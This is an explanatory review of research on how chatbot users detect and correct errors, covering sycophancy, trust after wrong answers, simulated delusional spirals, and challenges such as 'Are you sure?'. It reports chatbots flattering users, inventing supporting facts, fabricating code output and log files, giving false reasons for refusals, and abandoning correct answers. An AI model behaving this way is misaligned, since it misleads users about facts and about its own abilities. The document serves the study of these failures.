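People who ask a chatbot for personal advice have no measure like the scores the students saw after each change to their program. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this situation. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute and a chatbot's verdict on it, and imagined that they were the person asking. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of this chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

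When participants then wrote down their impressions, some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", or praised its "honest assessment". People who had used the non-sycophantic chatbot made such remarks about as often. In the second experiment, these descriptions were wrong for both chatbots, because their instructions had fixed the verdict in advance. Each participant used only one version, so none could see that the other would have judged the same story the opposite way.

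This misreading matters because people act differently on a neutral judgement than on a compliment. In the second experiment, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their own conduct as more right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. A participant could have suspected bias without writing it down, so the remarks about objectivity don't show that everyone missed it.

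In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, so that some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. Tone did not significantly affect how far a verdict shifted people's judgement of who was right. Someone who watches only for gushing language could therefore miss agreement expressed in a neutral tone.

### What tips users off

Some users do notice. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched for 73 words related to sycophancy on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users who took a chatbot's praise at face value had no reason to post, so the collection gives little evidence of how common noticing is, but it does show how people who noticed did so.

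Many Reddit users reacted first to the style. They were tired of replies that called an ordinary question "beautiful" or "perfect" and ended with a stock offer of further help. Some of Bo and colleagues' participants likewise treated an upbeat tone as a warning that the content might be wrong. Other Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT changed its position when they rephrased a question, or reversed an earlier answer, on subjects from dental care to car trouble. Inconsistency is the stronger clue because at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, while a flattering reply may still be correct.

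Some users then tested the chatbot deliberately. One, who relied on ChatGPT while building a startup, proposed business ideas with deliberately weak logic, and ChatGPT supported them anyway. Others asked about work whose quality they already knew, or posed as a different person to see whether the answer changed. Proposing a bad idea works as a test because the user already knows how the chatbot should respond. According to Sellen, people need a correct expectation like this to catch an error from its outcome. Someone who sincerely believed in the idea would take the same reply as confirmation.

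Users also compared ChatGPT's answer with a book, a web search or a different chatbot. Some reported that Claude or Gemini criticised what ChatGPT had praised. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence, because both may have learned from similar text and may lean towards pleasing the user.

All these methods require the user to know something about the subject or already suspect the chatbot. One participant in Bo and colleagues' experiment, who had recognised the sycophantic chatbot as the more agreeable one, said that wrong information is easy to spot in a field you know well. But this participant could not tell whether the chatbot's information in the experiment was wrong.

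### How often users question an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how often people question a chatbot in real conversations. They found 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations in WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had shared publicly. An AI model classified the replies. In 28.7% of them, the user asked the chatbot to support its answer, as in "What is your source?", or disputed it.

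This figure is consistent with the 12% of failed conversations that Potts and Sudhof classed as visible failures. Biswas and Lin counted only answers that users replied to, whether those answers were right or wrong, and did not assess whether the users' doubts were justified. Some people who seemed to accept an answer may also have checked it outside the chat. A human reviewer confirmed 89% of the sampled requests for support and 92% of the sampled disputes, but nobody measured how many the model had missed.

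Users were more likely to question replies that contained certain cues. Relative to accepting the answer, they were about 1.1 times as likely to ask for support when the reply expressed uncertainty, 1.2 times when it suggested checking, and 1.8 times when it declined part of the request. The cues may not have caused the doubts, since a hard question can make both the chatbot and the user hesitate. Biswas and Lin also did little better than chance at predicting the user's next move from the reply's features alone. A confidence trap usually lacks these cues, because the chatbot states the false claim without hedging.

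Replies also gave users little to check. When a reply said that "research shows" something but included no link, users had no source to open. The researchers detected appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of replies, but a web address in only 1.33%. After allowing for phrases their method wrongly counted as appeals to authority, they estimate that such appeals were 10 to 20 times as common as web addresses. Some links that users saw on the screen may be missing from the saved records.

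Users' questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five answers that users could have questioned, users questioned about 71% or more of those answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were in this group more often (14.0%) than those that began with a writing task (5.2%).

### Fluent users see more failures

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, found that people who are better at using chatbots run into more failures. They sampled about 27,000 conversations from a larger edition of WildChat, covering May 2023 to July 2025. For the main analysis, they excluded two large groups of near-identical conversations, which left 20,969. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each transcript and rated the user's fluency with AI as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers identified failures with the same method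 as in their earlier study. The mixed shares in the table were calculated by subtracting the two shares they report from 100%.

| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Of these, visible | 12% | 59% |
| Of these, invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Of these, mixed | about 2% | about 19% |

Highly fluent users attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale compared with 1.5 for the least fluent, which gave the chatbot more opportunities to fail. They refined the result together with the chatbot in 93% of their conversations, while the least fluent users did so in under 1% and mostly accepted what it gave them. When something went wrong, fluent users were more likely to salvage part of the result.

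Mixed conversations also contain a failure that the user let pass. Counting these together with the invisible failures, about 26% of the highly fluent users' conversations had at least one such failure, compared with about 21% for the least fluent. Fluent users reacted to far more problems, but they also had longer lists of requirements and harder tasks, so there was still plenty for them to miss.

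The link between fluency and visible failures is also partly built into the measure. Sonnet rated users' fluency from the transcript alone, counting critical questions and repeated refinement as signs of fluency and passive acceptance as a sign of its absence. A user who objects to a bad answer therefore tends to get a higher fluency rating, and the same objection makes the failure visible. Potts and Sudhof write that failures become more visible as users gain experience, but they compared different conversations and did not follow the same people over time, so their data cannot show whether a passive user would notice more with practice.

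## Whether experience or careful reasoning corrects the user's picture

Researchers can test whether practice makes someone better at spotting a chatbot's failures by controlling the chatbot's track record over several conversations with the same person. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments.

### Learning with and without the right answers

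Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Every question had two options, and students got only about half of them right. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

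The adviser argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. In the first four conversations, it agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, and the researchers varied how often it was right. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates talked to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about, 95% switched to the chatbot's answer if it had been right all four times before, 80% if it had been right twice, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The students did learn from its record, but 61% is still well above the roughly 40% who would have switched by guessing alone. On a question with two options, they could even have used a chatbot that was always wrong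 as a guide by choosing the opposite of what it recommended.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers, and the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the answers or not, which ruled out the possibility that the earlier results differed only because the groups did. It also made the test harder by having the chatbot argue, in the fifth conversation, against the answer that each student had gotten right with the most confidence (95% on average). The table shows how many students switched to the chatbot's answer in that conversation.

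| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure students who saw the answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure students who did not | 90% | 89% |
| Confident students who saw the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident students who did not | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. With a few dozen people in each group, a small amount of learning could have gone undetected. But the gap between the two kinds of chatbot was significantly larger when students saw the answers, both across the first two experiments and within the third.

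In the third experiment, some students received a one-line hint from the chatbot instead of a conversation. Hints persuaded far fewer people (17%, compared with 42% for conversations), but students learned how far to trust them in a similar way. With the answers shown, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without the answers, the figures were 19% and 16%. Students therefore seem to have kept track of how often the source was right, which they could do only when they were shown the answers.

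Students who did not see the answers still rejected many false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 48% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. Yet students who had been given only false claims were no warier in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

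Seeing the answers did not fully solve this problem either. In the first experiment, students whose chatbot had always been wrong rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. They were about equally inclined to think that it had made mistakes (5.7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9), although only the second explanation was true.

### Prior confidence and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared chatbots with people. Participants recruited online discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or a fellow participant told to argue for an assigned answer. The adviser had been right in either all or half of the earlier conversations, and everyone saw the correct answers. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

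Across all five conversations, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. In the fifth conversation, 90% switched to GPT-5's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly.

People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person and so learn more from its record. Another explanation is that the human advisers argued badly even when they were right. In 35% of the conversations where they defended the correct answer, they said something false, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". GPT-5 did so in under 5%.

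In the first conversation, before it had any track record, GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements, while human advisers won 50%. A perfect record raised GPT-5's share to 90%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it mostly by seeing errors. A user who never learns about the errors therefore has little reason to revise that early trust.

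Confidence gave participants some protection against false arguments. The researchers pooled conversations in which the chatbot's record could not affect the comparison. When participants had been 50% sure of their answer, a chatbot arguing for the truth had almost no advantage over one arguing for a falsehood. At 90%, the advantage was about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to talk out of their answers. But 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as experts in a subject did not resist persuasion better than others, but people who said they enjoyed thinking hard did resist it better.

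These conversations differed from ordinary use. The misleading chatbots were meant to persuade people of false answers, whereas everyday errors are usually unintended and mixed with many correct answers. All five conversations took place in one sitting, and participants earned nothing for being right. Months of use might teach people more, particularly in work such as programming, where they can test the results. But the researchers' feedback was immediate and certainly correct, which is rare in everyday use.

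### Trust after confidently wrong answers

People can also learn too much from errors. In an earlier study, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet on a simulated question-answering system. On each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement before learning the outcome. The questions had fictional premises because people in a trial with real ones had looked up the answers. This made the confidence figure participants' main clue in the study.

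Normally the system was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For one group, though, it answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with at least 70% confidence, then returned to normal. Afterwards this group bet an average of about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw this run of confident errors. Their judgments of the system were also correct less often (78%, compared with 89%).

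Users' discrimination, meaning their ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, recovered faster than their trust. In a follow-up experiment, people who had seen five confidently wrong answers judged 90% of the last twenty questions correctly, close to the 92% of those who had seen none. But they still bet less, 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. Some caution is reasonable after five such errors, but it cost them money because the system had become as reliable as it was before.

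Participants' distrust also spread from one subject to the other. When the confidently wrong answers were all in mathematics or all in trivia, participants lowered their bets on that subject by 0.94 cents and on the other by 0.53 cents. Betting less on the other subject would be sensible if the same weakness affected both, but participants had no evidence that it did.

### Generalising from a few answers

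Feedback on one of a chatbot's answers helps a user judge its other answers only if the user can tell which other questions the feedback bears on. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people making this inference. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral philosophy.

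For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people left their estimate unchanged. When they did change it, they often followed rules that would make sense for judging a person, such as that someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a harder one in the same subject. A statistical model fitted to the responses predicted that people would revise their estimate after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

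Language models don't always fit these rules. Meta's Llama-2 calculated a quantity in economics correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also tracked which positions the players held in a football match but failed a question with nearly the same wording. In each case, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

Inferences like these can make a more capable model worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do advanced calculus but fails at elementary calculus. A user of the first soon learns to give it only arithmetic, while a user of the second sees it solve an advanced problem, trusts it with all mathematics, and gets wrong answers to elementary calculus problems.

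Vafa and colleagues measured this effect with a score for each pair of questions:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers the second question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimated probability that it will, and α is the weight on avoiding wrong answers. A person who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α) needs to be 50% confident when α is 1 and 99% confident when α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored highest of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379), where the small model Alpaca scored highest (0.392).

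The reversal at the high threshold rests on tiny differences. The researchers used the fitted statistical model to estimate what people would believe, and considered only inferences from a single answer. The language models they tested are now old. The result is good evidence that a model can be more capable without being more predictable, but it cannot show how far this is true of current products.

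Other research gives reasons to doubt that seeing more examples would be enough to correct a user's picture of a chatbot. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which found that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for language models. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls inferring broad competence from one narrow success a fallacy of composition, and gives the example of relying on a companion chatbot during a mental health crisis. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes overestimates of AI from underestimates and argues that repeated use cannot fully eliminate either.

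### A model of a perfectly rational user

The people in these experiments may have failed to learn because they reasoned badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests what perfect reasoning would achieve by simulating a user who weighs evidence without error. It studies delusional spirals, long exchanges in which the user and chatbot each reinforce a false belief the other has expressed.

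The simulated user is deciding between two claims, for example that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous. The first is true, and she begins by giving each a probability of 50%. Every round of the conversation has four moves:

1. The user states one of the two views. She chooses at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
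2. The bot privately draws two facts that it could mention. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true view and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial bot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot makes the report that will most strengthen the view the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief using Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

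The bot is sycophantic in a proportion π of rounds and impartial in the rest. It responds only to what the user has just said, so it never plans to convince her of anything.

The naive user misreads the bot because she assumes it is always impartial. The informed user knows the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy, π, from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and estimates it during the conversation while also working out which claim is true.

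The naive user starts at odds of 1 to 1 on the false view and updates them by Bayes' rule. She thinks a report of a fact favouring the false view has a probability of 3/5 if that view is true and 2/5 if it is not, so each such report multiplies her odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. Each report favouring the true view divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the false view within 100 rounds. With eleven more reports favouring the false view than the true one, her odds are about 86 to 1, or 98.9%. A twelfth takes her past the threshold, to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

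A bot that is allowed to invent facts can confirm whatever the user says, and one limited to true facts can still choose which to report. Each of its two facts independently supports the true view with probability 3/5, so both do in 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, the bot has at least one true fact it could report in support of the false view. An impartial bot would report such a fact in only 40% of rounds.

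The bot also uses this choice to support the true view when the user states it, and it then finds a suitable fact in 84% of rounds. While she is at 50%, she states each view equally often, and on average 40% of the reports favour the false one, as with an impartial bot. But if early reports happen to favour the false view, she states it more often and the bot supports it more often. Once she is more than about 71% confident in the false view, she can expect more than half of the reports to support it. Three net confirmations take her past that point, to 77%.

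With these numbers and no limit on conversation length, a naive user would have about a 15% chance of a catastrophic spiral with a bot that was always sycophantic but never said anything false. With an impartial bot, her chance would be about 0.8%.

### What happened in the simulations

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The table compares the rate of catastrophic spirals with the rate for an impartial bot.

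| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic bot that may invent facts | Higher from π = 0.1, rising to about 50% at π = 1 | Much lower than for the naive user; higher than with an impartial bot from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declining |
| Sycophantic bot limited to true facts | Lower than with an inventing bot, but still higher than with an impartial one from π = 0.1 | Lower than for the naive user, but rising with π and higher than with an impartial bot from π = 0.2 |

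The figure is 50% because the bot's reports contain no information about vaccines when π is 1 and the bot may invent facts. The naive user is then as likely to end up certain of the false view as of the true one.

To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, the researchers also simulated a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user said. It also caused spirals in naive users, but fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every value of π above zero, because random errors don't become more frequent in one direction as the user grows more confident.

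For an informed user facing a bot that may invent facts, moderate sycophancy was more dangerous than extreme sycophancy. If a bot always agrees, the user can detect its sycophancy when she changes her mind, because its evidence changes too. An impartial bot would support a statement of the true view 60% of the time and a statement of the false view 40% of the time, so the chance that it would support ten statements in a row is at most 0.6%. An informed user who gets ten confirmations therefore suspects sycophancy and gives the reports little weight. When sycophancy is moderate, she sees enough disagreement to keep treating the bot as a source of information.

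A sycophantic bot limited to true facts is harder to detect than one that can invent them. Sometimes it has no fact that supports what the user said, so even a bot that is always sycophantic occasionally contradicts her, which makes it look more impartial. Limiting the bot to true facts helped the naive user, but made it more dangerous for the informed user, who was already alert to sycophancy.

### The same mechanism in people

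Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a closely related model on 557 people. Participants had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, proposed a rule and rated how likely it was to be right. GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences.

Suppose someone guesses that a rule is "numbers increasing by 2" when the real rule is broader. The example 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so it can't expose the mistake, but 2, 8, 14 would. Batista and Griffiths showed mathematically that if a chatbot draws its examples from the user's guess, a rational user who doesn't know this grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

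When GPT-5.1 had no special instructions about which sequences to show, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and their average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When it presented sequences from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. Both groups had the same task and number of rounds, but only the second regularly saw examples that did not depend on their guesses.

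The comparison with random sequences was exploratory, and more people in the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in a group whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses). The puzzle had low stakes and took most people about five minutes. The results support the mechanism in the simulations but don't show how often that mechanism produces serious false beliefs in everyday conversations.

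### Testing the argument

Chandra and colleagues use their simulations to argue that spirals do not show that users were lazy or irrational. Their argument has three premises:

1. An ideal reasoner handles evidence at least as well as any real user.
2. In the model, sycophancy makes even this reasoner more likely to become almost certain of something false, including when she knows about it and when the bot tells only the truth.
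3. Real conversations resemble the model in the ways that matter.

From these they conclude that careful reasoning and awareness of sycophancy will not reliably protect real users.

The naive user's case supports this conclusion less than it might seem. She weighs evidence perfectly, but she starts out certain that the bot is impartial. She therefore gives zero probability to its being biased, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so she can't come to suspect the bot however often it agrees with her. Her case shows that good reasoning doesn't correct a misreading the user is unable to question, but most real users can question theirs, even if they seldom do.

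The informed user is a better test of whether awareness helps, and she is far less likely to be misled than the naive user. Because her assumptions about the bot are correct, a standard result in probability theory limits her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false view to 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The naive user's chance reaches about 50%. Chandra and colleagues reasonably point out that a small increase in risk affects many people when a product has a billion users. For one person trying to correct a misreading, though, the large reduction in risk from being informed matters more.

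Real users are unlikely to benefit as much as the simulated informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports and calculates its likely bias after every message. A person who has read that chatbots flatter people knows much less. Chandra and colleagues note that two men whose spirals became news stories had suspected their chatbots of sycophancy and carried on anyway. The simulated user also switches between the two views, which exposes a bot that agrees with both. Someone who always argues for the same view would not see that contradiction.

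The researchers chose the model's numbers for plausibility and did not measure them. They report that other choices change the overall rate of spirals but not the general pattern. For example, a user who starts out 90% sure of the truth needs 17 net confirmations of the false view to become 99% sure of it, compared with 12 for the original user. A larger supply of facts would make spirals more likely, because a truthful bot with ten facts to choose from instead of two could find support for the false view in over 99% of rounds. The model also treats every report as new evidence, but a chatbot often repeats the same point in different words. That repetition should not persuade a careful reader twice, although it may persuade a less careful one.

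The value of π for real chatbots is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues estimate it at 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that this study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases involving medical and mathematical questions, but that models abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot selects evidence to please someone over a long conversation.

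The most important difference is that everything the simulated user learns comes through the bot. Real users can read a book, ask a friend or try something out. The model's numbers give an idea of how much this would help. When a naive user who is nearly certain of the false view talks to a bot that is always sycophantic but tells only the truth, each round moves her an average of 0.28 net confirmations further towards the false view (64% minus 36%). One independent fact from elsewhere would move her back by an average of 0.20 (60% minus 40%). One such fact per round would slow the spiral, and two would reverse it. If the bot could invent facts, reversing the spiral would take more than five per round.

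Outside evidence is therefore powerful in the model, but the user has to seek it out and weigh it properly. A person who is nearly certain has little reason to look, and may ask the chatbot about whatever they find. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots in such conversations sometimes dismissed counter-evidence.

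## Correcting the chatbot by talking to it

A user who suspects a problem can also raise it in the chat. This takes less effort than looking elsewhere, and it is how people usually sort out misunderstandings with each other.

### How people repair a misunderstanding

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, use the word "repair" for how people deal with trouble in hearing or understanding. In a 1977 paper, Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks distinguished starting a repair from carrying it out. A speaker who says "Tuesday, I mean Wednesday" does both. A listener who notices a problem usually only starts the repair, with "Huh?" or "Which day?", and leaves the speaker to finish it.

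If a listener wrongly believes they have understood, neither they nor the speaker starts a repair at first. In 1992 Schegloff described how speakers discover such misunderstandings. Suppose a woman asks a colleague "Do you have the report?" because she wants to know where it is, and he starts to hand it to her. She can tell from his response that he took the question as a request, and say "No, I just wanted to know who had it." Schegloff called repair at this point the last defence of shared understanding that the structure of conversation provides.

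Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan (1991) called the wider process grounding. Partners seek evidence, such as a nod or a fitting reply, that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. What they establish becomes common ground, which they can rely on later without repeating it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research in which people started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, and did so less often when they knew that their partner was an artificial agent.

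People who correct a misunderstanding in conversation assume that their partner's reply shows how the partner understood the last message, and that a correction the partner accepts will last. Both assumptions can fail with a chatbot. One user in the WildChat logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied gave the chatbot a link to an article and got a summary of something on a different topic. The user objected ("what are you talking about?") and supplied the article's title. This would have worked with a person who had read the wrong article, because they could then read the right one. The chatbot could not open links and had read neither article, so the user had noticed the error but mistaken its cause.

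Another user finished a debugging task and typed "clear", apparently to wipe the conversation. The chatbot answered "Understood!" and invited further questions, but it did not clear the conversation.

### What users try

*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), a thesis on WildChat conversations in which users caught an error, describes four ways users held the chatbot to account. They contradicted the false claim, tested the chatbot with a question whose answer they knew, asked why the error had happened, or complained. The thesis calls the chatbot's replies "performative accountability". The replies mirrored the user's attitude to the error with no understanding or memory behind them, and could mislead the user again.

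*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why people give chatbots so little useful feedback. It cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which under 4% contained any feedback, some of it as vague as "wrong". The researchers interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven worked in technology companies or universities and used chatbots for demanding tasks such as coding and research. The other five, including school teachers and retired people, mostly asked for facts or recommendations.

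When a conversation went wrong, most of the experienced users first rephrased or repeated the request. Some split the task into smaller pieces or added detail. If that failed, they restarted the conversation, tried another chatbot, or accepted a mediocre answer and fixed it themselves. One gave up after a chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice, and another gave up after 15 to 20 minutes. The inexperienced users often gave up without correcting anything. "I didn't know it was possible," one of them said about giving feedback.

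Sharma and colleagues group the obstacles into four barriers:

- Common ground: the chatbot drifts away from the goal, and the user has to keep restating it or start again.
- Verifiability: the chatbot invents facts or sources, and checking whether it has taken a correction on board costs so much effort that users skip it.
- Communication: users know that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot seldom asks what they mean.
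- Informativeness: the chatbot does too little or too much, and the user answers with something like "try again", which gives it nothing to work with.

These barriers affect people who have already noticed a problem. The communication barrier is the hardest to overcome for someone who misreads the chatbot, because explaining what went wrong requires the understanding they lack. The interview sample was small and drawn largely from people whose employers were exploring such tools, so it is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

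### When the chatbot cannot do what the user asks

A request for something the chatbot can't do should be a good opportunity to correct a user's misunderstanding, since an accurate reply would tell them about the limit. O'Brien and colleagues found five kinds of reply in their 450 conversations, and a single conversation could contain several.

| Reply | Example | What the user can learn about the limit |
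|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I cannot run the code myself" | The limit itself, if the stated reason is right |
| Qualified answer | A program for extracting data from a web page, with a note that details depend on the site | That the program may not fit, but not that the chatbot never saw the page |
| Different task | A program that would draw a graph, in place of the graph | Only a hint, which looks like a choice |
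| Fabricated compliance | "Here's the result of running the above code", followed by made-up output | Nothing, and the reply is false evidence of an ability |
| Attempt without comment | The solution to an equation, with no word on how the chatbot got it | Nothing, and a right answer makes it look like a calculator |

Fabricated compliance is the most damaging because it hides the failure that the user would need to notice. A partial check can also miss it. One user gave the chatbot eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a program and then made up its output, which listed two combinations. Both do add up to 389, so a user who checked only the addition would not have noticed that each contains a number that was not on the list.

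A search for phrases such as "I cannot" found explicit refusals in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). Refusals were most common when users asked for pictures or other non-text output (62.9%) and much less common when users assumed web access (25.3%). A text-only chatbot can write as if it had read a web page more easily than it can fake a picture. Of the users who assumed web access, 18% did so again in another conversation. None of those who asked for non-text output repeated that mistake.

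This fits the idea that people learn from failures they can see. But people who got a refusal may also have stopped using the chatbot, which would remove them from the logs. The researchers identified users by internet address, which is imprecise, and their selection rules favoured conversations that were about pictures and included a refusal. The models were also older, so the logs are better evidence of what kinds of reply chatbots give than of how often current products give them.

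Refusals can mislead too. The chatbot refused one request to extract data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when the relevant limit was that it had no web access. It abandoned other refusals when users persisted. One user repeatedly asked to see a log file whose name was only a placeholder in the chatbot's own example code. The chatbot correctly explained this at first, but after more requests it made up a log file and printed its contents.

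### What "Are you sure?" can tell the user

The easiest way to challenge a chatbot is to ask "Are you sure?" If it retracts its answer, the user feels they have found a mistake. The more often the chatbot also retracts correct answers, the weaker the evidence that the retracted answer was wrong.

Suppose a chatbot retracts 60% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones when challenged, and the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer is wrong. In 100 such cases, the chatbot would retract 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 48 of the 80 right ones. Wrong answers would then account for 16 of the 64 retractions, or 25%. A retraction should therefore raise the user's estimated chance of an error only from 20% to 25%. If the chatbot stands by its answer, that chance falls to about 11%.

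Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave each of four models 200 mathematics and reasoning problems and measured how it responded when challenged. They replied to each answer separately with "Are you sure?" and with "You are wrong!".

| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers fixed | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers fixed |
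|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 14 of 169 | 11 of 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 93 of 131 | 11 of 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 30 of 133 | 11 of 67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 14 of 73 | 18 of 127 |

A retraction is much stronger evidence of an error from some models than from others. GPT-5.2 changed 54% of its right answers after "Are you sure?". Even if it had also changed every wrong answer, a retraction would raise a user's estimate of the chance that the first answer was wrong from 20% to only about 32%. With Gemini 3 Pro, a retraction would raise the same estimate to at least 83%, although that figure rests on nine answers. The effect of wording also differs by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly stood by its answers after the question but gave in to the flat contradiction, while GPT-5.2 lost more right answers after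 the question than after the contradiction. A user can't see these differences in a single reply.

The rates also depend on what the user asked. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on questions of fact, explanation and advice in subjects from health to history, and collected 32,340 replies. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of replies, the lowest rate of all, while a small DeepSeek model did so in about 40%. About 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were right, and models probably give more answers that they will easily abandon when the questions are hard mathematics. Saadat and Nemzer work for TELUS Digital, a company that sells AI services, and tested fewer questions. The two results don't contradict each other, but users can't apply the rates from either study to a different kind of question.

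A challenge can still improve answers on average. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". Lee's rule for when this helps uses three rates:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy when a is below c/(c + k), where a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. One model, Qwen3-4B, began with 66% of its answers right. When it could write up to about 750 words before settling on an answer, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. At those rates, the challenge would have lowered accuracy if the model had begun with more than about 76% right. When it could write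 only about 70 words, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and accuracy did not rise.

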